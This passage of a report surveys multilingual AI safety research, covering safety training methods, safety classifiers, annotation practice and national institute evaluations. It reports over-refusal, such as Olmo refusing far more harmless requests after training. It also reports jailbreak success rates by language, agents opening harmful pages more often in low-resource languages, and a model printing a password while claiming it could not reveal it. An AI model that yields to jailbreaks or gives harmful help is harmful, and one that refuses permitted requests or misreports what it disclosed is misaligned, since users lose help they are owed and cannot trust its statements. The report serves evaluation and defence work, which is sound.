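DPO did not reduce the rate for Swahili, while MPO cut it by more than two thirds. Scores for conversation, knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that mathematics scores rose outside English. Using the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one raised the average rate from 31.9% to 58.2%.

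MPO did less well in an independent test. When the ETH team ran the public MPO model on MultiJail, it gave unsafe answers to an average of 3.9% of prompts outside English, slightly more than the original Llama's 3.3%. The two teams' results probably differ because they defined failure differently. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if it was a meaningful refusal, so irrelevant replies were failures, while the ETH team counted only unsafe compliance. Much of MPO's gain may therefore come from turning irrelevant replies into clear refusals, which is useful but less important than stopping dangerous answers.

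### Making translations of a request look alike inside the model

A preference pair in Pashto needs two Pashto answers, and machine translation may spoil both. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, need only the request in Pashto. Their method runs ordinary safety training in one language and adds a penalty when translations of the same request produce different activations:

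L_total = L_safety + λ · L_consistency

For each request, the method takes the activation at the last token in every language, passes it through a small trainable layer and scales the result to length 1. It then calculates the singular values of this set of vectors, which measure how much of the set lies along each independent direction. Two vectors at right angles have singular values of 1 and 1, while two parallel ones have √2 and 0. The penalty is lowest when all the vectors lie along one line, because the largest singular value is then as large as possible compared with the rest. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary safety training.

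The table shows the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were safe. The test requests came from the same collection as the training requests.

| Language | Original | DPO | DPO with consistency | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 81.1% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% | 77.2% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% | 70.6% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% | 59.4% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% | 42.8% |
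| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 4.4% |

Ordinary DPO barely transferred to Swahili or Kurdish, as Shen's results suggested, and adding the extra penalty nearly closed the gap. MPO did much worse here than in the paper that introduced it, although researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own. Bu and colleagues report little loss of general ability, which they measured with multiple-choice knowledge questions.

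The size of the improvement in Swahili is surprising, because Shin and Hwang, whose method comes next, could not make a newer Qwen model any safer in that language. The consistency penalty may have taught the model to connect Swahili requests with their English versions, or the model may have learned to refuse whenever it sees Swahili. Testing the model only on harmful requests can't distinguish these explanations.

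*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also does not need answers in the target language. Its training covered four of the ten languages in the evaluation, and it reports improvements for languages at all resource levels, with general ability well preserved.

### Combining layers from two models

People who adapt an open model to their own language often have no safety data in that language. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, propose a way to borrow safety from English without training the adapted model again. It has four steps:

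1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples.
2. Fine-tune another copy on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in the target language.
3. For each layer, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, relative to the layer's size and to that copy's changes elsewhere.
4. Build a new model that takes each layer from whichever copy changed it more, or averages the two if the changes are similar.

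The table gives harmful-answer rates on MultiJail, as judged by Gemma 3. The "mixed" column is for a single model trained on both kinds of data together.

| Model and language | Original | Language only | English safety only | Mixed | Combined layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 37.8% | 57.9% | 11.8% | 37.1% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 42.8% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 32.7% | 31.2% |
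| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 47.4% | 49.3% | 31.5% | 42.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 55.9% | 58.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 10.7% | 44.6% | 6.6% | 11.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 32.0% | 36.8% | 31.5% | 34.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, Telugu | 50.0% | 52.8% | 51.2% | 52.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 72.9% | 73.4% | 75.8% | 73.0% | 74.3% |

The Llama model with only English safety training was safer than the combined one in all four languages. Combining layers is meant to keep the benefit of the language tuning, and Shin and Hwang report that the combined models perform about as well as the language-tuned ones on knowledge, reading and mathematics. In Qwen, English safety training helped in Korean but had almost no effect in the other three languages. No method made Qwen safer in Swahili, according to this judge's ratings.

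The second judge, Qwen3Guard, gave very different rates from Gemma 3, such as 14.7% rather than 55.9% for the original Llama in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues had measured 37.8% for the same model on the Swahili part of MultiJail. Methods can therefore be compared reliably only within one paper, where the same judge scored all of them.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses a formula instead of training to change a small share of a model's weights. On the small Llama-3.2-1B, the number of unsafe answers to 313 requests fell from 104 to 38 in Indonesian but only from 179 to 144 in Bengali, and rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew.

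### Whether better language ability brings safety

Wang and colleagues, who made the XSafety test, found in 2023 that Llama 2 Chat was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in other languages. They attributed its advantage in other languages to its stronger underlying model, an early version of the common assumption that the gap will close by itself as models improve in those languages. But Meta had also given Llama 2 Chat much more safety training than Vicuna had received, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from that of safety training.

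Before safety training, Llama 2 followed requests better in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, but the share of its responses that were harmful was about the same in both. The gap in harmful responses appeared only after safety training, which worked better in the languages the model knew well.

Shin and Hwang's language-tuned models are a more direct test. Tuning on ordinary instructions in the target language made the models less safe in 15 of 16 comparisons, covering four languages, two models and two judges. Safety fell by far the most in Korean. Better Korean may not be the cause, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in any language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment in which even harmless examples in an invented language weakened them. Whatever the cause, someone who adapts a model to a new language may end up with a less safe model.

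Larger models aren't reliably safer either. On translated HarmBench requests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, gave harmful answers 13.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version. On localized prompts, the larger version did better, at 6.0% compared with 12.2%.

Safety training seems to transfer better to languages a model handles well, as the correlation with sentence matching in mGPT suggests. But without added safety training, greater ability in a language can also make harmful answers more usable.

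### Low-resource languages and over-refusal

The methods that change weights have had some testing in low-resource languages, but the choice is narrow. Zhao and colleagues used Bengali and Swahili, Shin and Hwang added Telugu, and Bu and colleagues went furthest with Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. The ETH team's evaluation has the widest coverage, and its results vary a lot by model. These are harmful-answer rates before and after training:

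| Language | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Nepali (not in training) | 6.3% → 1.9% | 23.1% → 7.5% | 30.9% → 3.5% |
| Hausa (not in training) | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Amharic | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |

Olmo became four times as likely to answer harmfully in Amharic, even though Amharic was in the training data. This is most likely because the original Olmo could hardly write Amharic. Training on helpful Amharic answers may have taught it to respond before it had reliably learned when to refuse.

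The ETH team also measured over-refusal, using the matching harmless requests in each language. After both stages of training, the average over-refusal rate outside English fell from 10.3% to 6.3% in Apertus and rose slightly in Llama, from 4.5% to 5.3%. In Olmo it rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, so part of Olmo's improvement came from refusing more requests in general. These rates may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

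The main usefulness tests for MPO, the consistency penalty and layer swapping cover knowledge, mathematics, reading or general conversation. None of them includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous. Aziz and colleagues did measure refusals of harmless requests in six low-resource languages, but their repair, unlike these three methods, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The consistency penalty raised the share of safe answers in Swahili from 7% to 93%. A multiple-choice test can't show whether that model would still answer a harmless question in Swahili, such as how to store bleach safely.

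## Safety classifiers outside English and the people who label their data

A safety classifier can protect users without any change to the main model, but only if it works in their language. It can fail by letting harmful text through or by blocking harmless text.

### From labelled examples to a decision

To train a classifier, developers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier gives each text a score p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a penalty:

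penalty = −log p for a harmful text, and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one

A harmful text that scores 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections. Many recent classifiers are language models that output "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability they assign to "unsafe" can serve as the score.

A classifier trained this way may simply learn to react to alarming words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a remedy from the company Astroware AI. For each type of harmful request, the developers generated harmless ones with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or defence against hacking. They included both harmful and harmless requests in 46 languages, so that the classifier would not treat the language itself as a sign of harm.

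The system then blocks every text that scores above a threshold. The scores below are invented, for four harmful and four harmless requests in each language and a threshold of 0.5:

| Language | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests | Harm missed | False alarms | Threshold that would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |
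| Language A | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.3 |
| Language B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.7 |
| Language C | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.52, 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | None |

Lowering the shared threshold to 0.3 would catch all the harm in A, but it would also block every harmless request in B. Separate thresholds would solve the problem in A and B. In C, harmful and harmless requests have overlapping scores, so the system needs a better classifier or a person to review the uncertain cases.

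Most papers report a single number, F1, which combines the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × harm caught / (2 × harm caught + harm missed + false alarms)

F1 is usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100. It doesn't show whether a classifier more often misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones, and it depends on the share of harmful texts in the test set. A classifier that flags everything scores 67 if half the texts are harmful, and 100 if all of them are.

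### A separate threshold for each language

Vangala and Vangala (2026) tested separate thresholds for different languages on texts from Africa in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, but the tasks did not involve safety. They trained one small model to sort news articles in 16 languages into seven topics, and another to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The system was allowed to mislabel at most 10% of texts and had to send uncertain ones to a person.

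They set the threshold using a sample of texts with known labels. They recorded the probability the model gave to each text's correct label, then chose a threshold that 90% of these probabilities met. For a new text, the system keeps every label whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one label remains, the system assigns it; otherwise, a person decides.

With one cut-off for all languages, the system met its target on average but not in Somali. It labelled about 90% of the Somali articles automatically and got 79.5% of those right, so about 19% of all Somali articles received a wrong label. With a separate cut-off, 94.4% of the automatic Somali labels were correct, but the share of articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. In Amharic and Xitsonga, about 85% of tweets were sent to a person. The model had no training data in Oromo, but with the shared cut-off it labelled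 9.3% of Oromo tweets automatically, with 33.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing among three labels. With a separate cut-off, 96.8% of Oromo tweets were sent to a person.

Setting each cut-off took only 100 to 200 labelled texts. A safety classifier would probably need more, because harmful requests are rare. If 2% of requests are harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain about four harmful ones. A 10% limit on the overall error rate would also be useless, since a classifier that passed everything would be wrong only 2% of the time. Developers would have to set a separate limit on missed harmful requests and find enough harmful examples to measure them. The sample must also resemble real traffic. When Vangala and Vangala used the dataset's official development and test sets instead of a random split, the correct label in Moroccan Arabic met the cut-off only 79.8% of the time. People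 who change their wording to avoid detection would make this problem worse.

### What claims of 17 to 119 languages mean

When developers say a safety classifier supports a language, they may have trained it on that language, tested it on that language, or only started from a model that handles the language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that the multilingual data behind these claims is largely machine-translated from English.

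In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 1.91 million exchanges between people and chatbots in 17 languages, none of them low-resource. Translation software produced 1.47 million of these from an English dataset, and each translation kept the label of its original. On the team's own test, also made of translations, the best version had an F1 of 87 for detecting harmful requests and 74 for harmful answers. On XSafety, it scored 72 in English but 35 in the other languages, although the labels for that test came from models rather than people. Removing the worst translations from the training data did not reliably help.

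*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives the clearest figures on both missed harm and false alarms, using the PolyGuard test for a classifier that checks answers. The test has 1,709 conversations, each in all 17 languages. The multilingual version missed 360 harmful answers and flagged 1,482 harmless ones. Only 16.6% of the answers were harmful, so it missed about 7.5% of the harmful answers and flagged about 6.1% of the harmless ones. In Hindi it missed 22.2% of the harmful answers (about 63), compared with 4.6% (about 13) in English for the same conversations. The earlier HaloGuard, which checks requests, missed 9.5% of harmful requests and had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, but those are averages over seven English tests.

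Alibaba claims the widest coverage for its classifier, Qwen3Guard, at 119 languages and dialects. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the training set has 1.19 million examples, of which 27% are in Chinese and 22% in English. Thirteen languages make up about 95% of the data. The developers used their own translation model to produce examples in 15 additional languages, so coverage of most of the 119 probably depends on the underlying Qwen3 model's general ability. The classifier also has a middle label, "controversial", which a company can treat as safe or unsafe, in effect choosing between two thresholds. That choice applies to every language unless the company sets it separately for each one.

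Bansal and Mishra (2025) rely on transfer between languages in *CREST*. They translated the MultiJail requests into 100 languages, averaged the activations that a multilingual model produced for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. They then chose one or two languages from each group, 13 in total, and trained a classifier on 30,000 English examples and their translations into the other 12. The larger version had an average F1 of 86.3 in English, 83.9 in Hausa and 82.6 in Icelandic, though it was not trained on Hausa or Icelandic. For Sindhi, training on Hindi worked about as well as training on Sindhi itself (86.1 and 85.6).

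These results look better than they are, partly because three of the six tests contain only harmful requests. A classifier that flagged everything would get full marks on those. Another test, from JailbreakBench, pairs harmful requests with an equal number of harmless ones on similar topics. The larger version scored 78.1 on it in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, compared with 67 for flagging everything. All the non-English tests in this comparison were machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which has naturally collected examples, the larger version scored only 56.8. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge both limits.

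### Accuracy on other tests

Developers of competing classifiers have published scores by language. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives these F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic text:

| Classifier | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Languages not listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.8 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
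| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |

WildGuard, trained on English, is the best of the four in English but almost useless in Arabic. Qwen3Guard does far better outside English, so multilingual training helps. Llama Guard has almost no gap because it does badly everywhere. In a different comparison, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports higher scores in Arabic than in English for Qwen3Guard-4B's looser setting (90.7 against 88.9) and Llama Guard 3 (80.0 against 66.9).

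Shin and Hwang compared labels from the safety classifier Qwen3Guard with human labels on 50 answers per language. The labels matched for 100% of answers in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. With only 50 answers, the true Swahili figure could easily be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The annotators also worked from Korean translations, so some of the disagreement may come from the translations rather than the classifier.

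### Written policies and African languages

Some newer classifiers have no fixed list of harms. A company gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy along with each text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks it. This could let a hospital in Kenya and a bank in Ghana use different rules. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives no classification results by language. It does include a test of academic knowledge in 14 languages, though it notes that this test does not directly measure classification. The larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting.

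Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) did measure that in *UbuntuGuard*. They started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written for a Google project. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and two other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the policies and conversations into African languages, ten of which remained in the final test. The table gives F1 scores for some of the 15 models.

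| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1, general-purpose | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

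The last three apply their own built-in rules, which helps explain their low scores even in English. The models that can follow a supplied policy lost 12 to 15 points when only the conversation changed language. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost another 30 points when the policy was translated as well, so a company that uses it would do better to keep its policy in English.

The texts in the last column, which Abdullahi and colleagues call "full localization", are machine translations of English ones rather than localized prompts. The policies translated much worse than the conversations. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 100, the Igbo conversations averaged 92 and the Igbo policies 43. The team discarded pairs in which either part scored 70 or less, but some of the remaining drop may come from awkwardly translated policies.

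*AfriGuard* tested classifiers on about 1,000 requests in each of ten African languages and on English versions of the same requests. Nearly half of the specialised classifiers had an F1 of 53 or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harm, while the others erred mostly by blocking harmless requests, so no single adjustment would suit all of them. General-purpose models from the large developers made far fewer errors of both kinds. Training on local data also worked well. A 270-million-parameter classifier trained on the paper's own examples was competitive with the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma.

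The best models are expensive to run on every message. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and costly, and that the company uses smaller classifiers to decide which messages its internal equivalent should check. If the smaller classifier misses a harmful message in Yoruba, the better model never checks it.

### Agents that open web pages

An agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to open web pages or send messages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured how the language of a harmful request affects an agent's tool use. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page containing harmful help, and counted how often the models opened the page. On average, the models opened it 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% of the time across six other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 21.3%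 of the pages in English, 23.6% in Chinese and 77.4% in Igbo.

When asked to summarise a harmless page, four closed models opened it about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. Translation errors explain only a little of this rise. When the researchers kept only the best translations, the average increase in Igbo across all ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points.

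After opening a page, the closed models gave harmful answers more often in the four lower-resource languages (60.7%) than in English (46.5%), while the rate for the smallest models fell. Opening a page is not harmful in itself, but a tool that sends a message or a payment can do harm before there is any answer to check, so agents need a classifier that runs before the tool does.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that language had little average effect on safety classifiers. Across five small models, the share of harm caught fell by 0.7 points in high-resource languages and 0.9 points in low-resource ones, where false alarms also rose by 0.9 points. This is some of the best evidence that the gap can be small. However, one of the models changed its decision in 11.1% of cases in Amharic and 10.8% in Swahili. Some changes happen with any rewording, and adjusting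 for that cut another classifier's figure for Turkish from 9.3% to 4.8%. The remaining changes can still matter to users, even if changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

### Translating everything into English first

Instead of using a multilingual classifier, a company could translate each text into English and use the best English classifier. Bansal and Mishra's results on IndicSafe, a set of safety examples in Indian languages, suggest that this helps. The larger CREST classifier scored 81.8 on the original texts and 84.9 on English translations, and PolyGuard scored 91.4 on the translations, although it supports few of the original languages. Most models in the AfriGuard test also did better in English. But the English texts in that test were the originals, so the difference is roughly the most that perfect translation could gain.

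Gaikwad argues that translation removes slang, local euphemisms, political and religious references and the mixing of languages, all of which can show that a text is harmful. Nobody has measured how often classifiers miss harmful text for this reason. Mixed-language text is also hard to classify when it hasn't been translated. On one set of harmful requests, mixing languages lowered F1 from 94 to 89 for PolyGuard and from 91 to 50 for MD-Judge, an older classifier.

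Translation also creates a mismatch, because the classifier checks the English version while the main model answers the original. If the translation makes a harmful request look innocent, as some of the MultiJail translations did, the classifier passes the English version and the model may answer the harmful original. This risk is greatest where translation is worst. Translation quality for Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, was almost zero on the scale Abdullahi and colleagues used, and they dropped the language from the test.

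Translating a long answer may well take more computation than checking it, because a translation model has to generate the whole text, while a classifier can give its decision in a word or two. Translation also causes delay. One version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer token by token as the main model generates it, which is hard to do through translation because word order differs between languages. Translation therefore makes most sense for short requests in languages that the translation model handles well and the classifier doesn't.

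### Who labels the examples

All of these systems depend on someone deciding which texts are harmful. Few projects have many people to do this in each language:

| Project | Human checkers | Amount checked |
|---|---|---|
| *AfriGuard* | Three native speakers and a coordinator in each of ten languages | About 2,000 requests per language |
| Kumar and colleagues | Three online workers per item, in 16 languages | 50 items per language |
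| *Disentangling Language Effects* | One graduate student each for English, Chinese and Hindi; none for the other four languages | 400 answers per language |
| Abdullahi and colleagues | One volunteer each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa; none for the other African languages | 20 items per language |

The AfriGuard team recruited its 30 annotators, most with a background in linguistics or translation, through an African AI community and paid them more than the average daily wage in their countries. But a model, xAI's Grok 3, wrote the scenarios and requests in English, and the annotators rated them and corrected the translations. They found nearly all the scenarios plausible in most languages, but only 85% in Wolof.

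Models also do much of the labelling. For Qwen3Guard, several versions of Qwen voted on each example, and the developers reported an F1 above 90 against a small set of human labels. Voting removes random mistakes but not those that all the versions share, which are likely to be more common in languages the models handle poorly. The developers also trained one version of the classifier to be strict and another to be lenient, and applied the "controversial" label where the two conflicted, so that label does not come from human disagreement either.

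People often disagree about what is harmful. Kumar and colleagues' annotators had an average agreement score of only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Their majority labels for an English text and its translation agreed at 0.94, so translation was not the main reason for the disagreement. The AfriGuard annotators reached 0.985, and in four languages they agreed on every request. Their agreement was high partly because Grok had written each request to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe, while real messages are often less clear. The AfriGuard team also asked annotators in languages with low agreement to review their work before it calculated the final scores.

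Disagreement among annotators affects the classifier's scores. Suppose 60% of a language's speakers would call a certain kind of insult harmful. If a different speaker labels each example, the average training penalty is lowest when the classifier gives these insults a score of 0.6. It then blocks them at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Taking the majority of three annotators would only reduce the share of these insults labelled harmless from 40% to 35%.

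If one person labels every example, the classifier learns that person's view. For insults that people judge differently, a strict annotator pushes the score towards 1 and a lenient one pushes it towards 0, so the classifier raises more false alarms or misses more harm in that language. Testing won't reveal the problem if the same person labelled the test data. A second annotator would at least show the developers that people disagree.

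## Tests by national AI institutes and by developers

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models and can call on native speakers who know local law. In the months up to February 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led tests of two open models in ten languages, working with institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the safety results as indicative, because the main aim was to develop a shared method.

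### The joint exercise

The two models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The institutes call them Model A and Model B in the results and have not disclosed which is which. The full English set has 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaking attempts, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts are harmless questions on the same topics. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts for the exercise, using both human translators and software, and native speakers checked the translations.

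Human annotators marked an answer as acceptable if it was safe and relevant, and noted separately whether it was a refusal. A third model, used as a judge, labelled the same answers. Where the labels differed, the published rates use the human label.

Model A's acceptability rate averaged 85.1% and was above 80% in every language. Model B's averaged 73.7% and was above 60% in every language. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of data, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Some languages had an incomplete set of prompts. Cantonese had only 148 and Farsi 248, with no jailbreaking attempts in either, and some of the main figures may exclude such languages.

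Each institute also wrote about the languages it had annotated, and these chapters show much more variation than the averages:

| Language | Result compared with English |
|---|---|
| French | About 1 point apart on average; 6 to 8 points better on private information, 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking |
| Japanese | Jailbreaking succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model (English 26.3%) and 33% against the other (English 23%) |
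| Korean | In 127 jailbreaking cases where the answers really differed, the attack worked only in Korean 98 times and only in English 29 times |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable where the English answer was acceptable; no jailbreaking tests |
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as common as in English; no jailbreaking tests |
| Swahili | The two models differed from each other by up to 31 points within a category |

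Of the five categories, protection against jailbreaking was the weakest in every language, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest in most languages. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. Compared with the best of those languages, Model A did about 8% worse in English and Model B about 14% worse.

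Jailbreaking may account for most of the overall gap. It makes up 36% of the full set, so if every prompt counts equally, a 37-point difference like the one in Japanese would lower a model's overall score by about 13 points, even if the model did equally well in both languages on everything else. The exercise is usually summarised as showing that other languages are slightly less safe than English, but that overall difference would then combine a large gap on jailbreaking with small or mixed differences on the other tests.

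That kind of test is also the least like an ordinary harmful request. A typical prompt gives the model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, followed by an attempt to make the model break it. Breaking the rule usually harms nobody. In a real product, the rule would come from the company, separately from the user's message, but the institutes put the rule and the attack in a single message. They acknowledge that this leaves it unclear which instruction should take priority. In French, the type of attack also mattered more than the language did, with the models resisting over 90% of attempts of one type and only 20% of another.

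Translation errors affected some of these tests too. In Malay, changing a single word made a model misread a harmless translation task and refuse it. A prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, a much more innocent request.

### Where the model judge went wrong

Almost every result in this field depends on a model judge, because few teams can pay native speakers to read thousands of answers. The joint exercise is one of the better checks on this practice, since people labelled the answers in all ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten:

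| Language | Disagreement | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Missed refusals and missed unacceptable answers |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Garbled answers, and instructions that came with a warning |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Partial leaks of protected information |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Refusals that did not come at the start of the answer |
| French | 8.3% | Missed refusals, and warnings that the judge took as sufficient |
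| Korean | 6.7% | Answers that raised the legal problem without refusing |

Disagreement did not follow resource level. It was highest in Japanese and at most 5% in Swahili, whereas Akinode and colleagues found that their judge agreed less with native speakers in lower-resource languages. Differences between annotators probably explain part of this. Most languages had very few annotators, and a strict annotator will disagree with a lenient judge in any language.

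The percentages also seem to combine two kinds of disagreement. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 97% of the time, so most of the 8.3% must concern whether it was a refusal. For measuring safety, a missed refusal matters much less than a missed harmful answer. Japan's institute published enough detail to separate them, for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property:

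| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to the annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to the annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, also refusals to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers and flagged no acceptable ones. With the judge alone, the institute would have reported that 10.3% and 2.8% of the answers were unacceptable, while the annotators' figures were 20.3% and 7.5%. If a judge misses fewer harmful answers in English than in Japanese, a test that relies on it will understate the safety gap between the two languages.

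Disagreements arose most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. Both models refused one request about deceptive advertising in English, but one of them answered the Telugu version with a step-by-step procedure and a short note on ethics. The judge accepted that answer because it discussed ethics. People can make the same mistake if their instructions allow it. The guidelines required the Cantonese annotator to accept a detailed answer about making fake videos of a public figure because it came with a warning, and the annotator questioned whether they were right.

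The judge also missed indirect refusals, because it recognised a refusal only at the beginning of an answer. Farsi answers often explained the problem first, or offered a legal alternative without ever declining. Annotators saw similar answers in French, Japanese and Korean. Vij and colleagues attribute this style to politeness, arguing that speakers of these languages would find a flat refusal rude, which is plausible but untested. In Swahili the judge made the opposite error and labelled many more answers as refusals than the annotators did, yet it still missed a refusal that began with a plain apology.

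Garbled and irrelevant answers were more common in Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, and they caused problems for both the annotators and the judge. The institutes added a "not applicable" label partway through, but many Telugu answers still counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant. The Telugu annotator thought that a model with so little testing in the language should usually reply that it doesn't understand, but the models almost never did. In Malay, the judge often overlooked invented facts.

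Some errors were simpler. In one French test, the model printed the password it was supposed to protect while saying it could not reveal it, and the judge decided that the attack had failed. The judge also accepted an English story about a gunslinger with a Western name but rejected the Farsi version, in which the character had an Afghan name. One example can't establish a bias, but changing only the names would be an easy way to test for one.

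### How far to trust the annotators

The human labels are a better standard than the judge's, but in the Japanese part of the exercise, and apparently elsewhere, annotators could see the judge's label before choosing their own. This probably made them agree with the judge more often, so the true rates of disagreement may be higher than those in the table.

Four reviewers in Korea often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they reread the same answer. Occasionally the judge's explanation persuaded them. French and English annotators reached different verdicts on similar answers because one thought the details were specific enough to act on and the other did not. Overall, though, when an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different labels, more than 80% of the cases reflected real differences between the answers, so the annotators' inconsistency can't explain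 most of the gap.

Some labels depended on which country's law the annotator applied. One prompt, meant to test copyright protection, asked for the text of a poem by T. S. Eliot. The Cantonese annotator judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired, so the models could give the whole poem without doing anything wrong.

Vij and colleagues also point out that the results for each language come from a single run. They repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results consistent enough to use one run. They add that two models can't represent the whole field, and that prompts written from scratch in each language would be better than translations.

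### Replies in the wrong language

The models often replied in a different language from the prompt. One of them answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. One model used English for 62% of its answers to 400 Japanese prompts and for over 75% of its answers to Telugu prompts. Model B used English for 35% of its answers to Farsi prompts.

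An English answer can be safe but useless to someone who reads only Telugu. English answers also make the acceptability rates harder to interpret. If a model answers Telugu requests in English, it may refuse as reliably as it does for English speakers, in which case its Telugu score will be close to its English score without showing that it can refuse in Telugu. The exercise did not compare the acceptability of answers in English with that of answers in the language of the prompt, though the institutes could do so with the labels they already have.

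### Anthropic's results in seven languages

Developers run their own tests before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026, give results in seven languages for clearly harmful requests and for harmless requests on sensitive topics. The harmful-answer rates below are 100% minus the published share of harmless answers.

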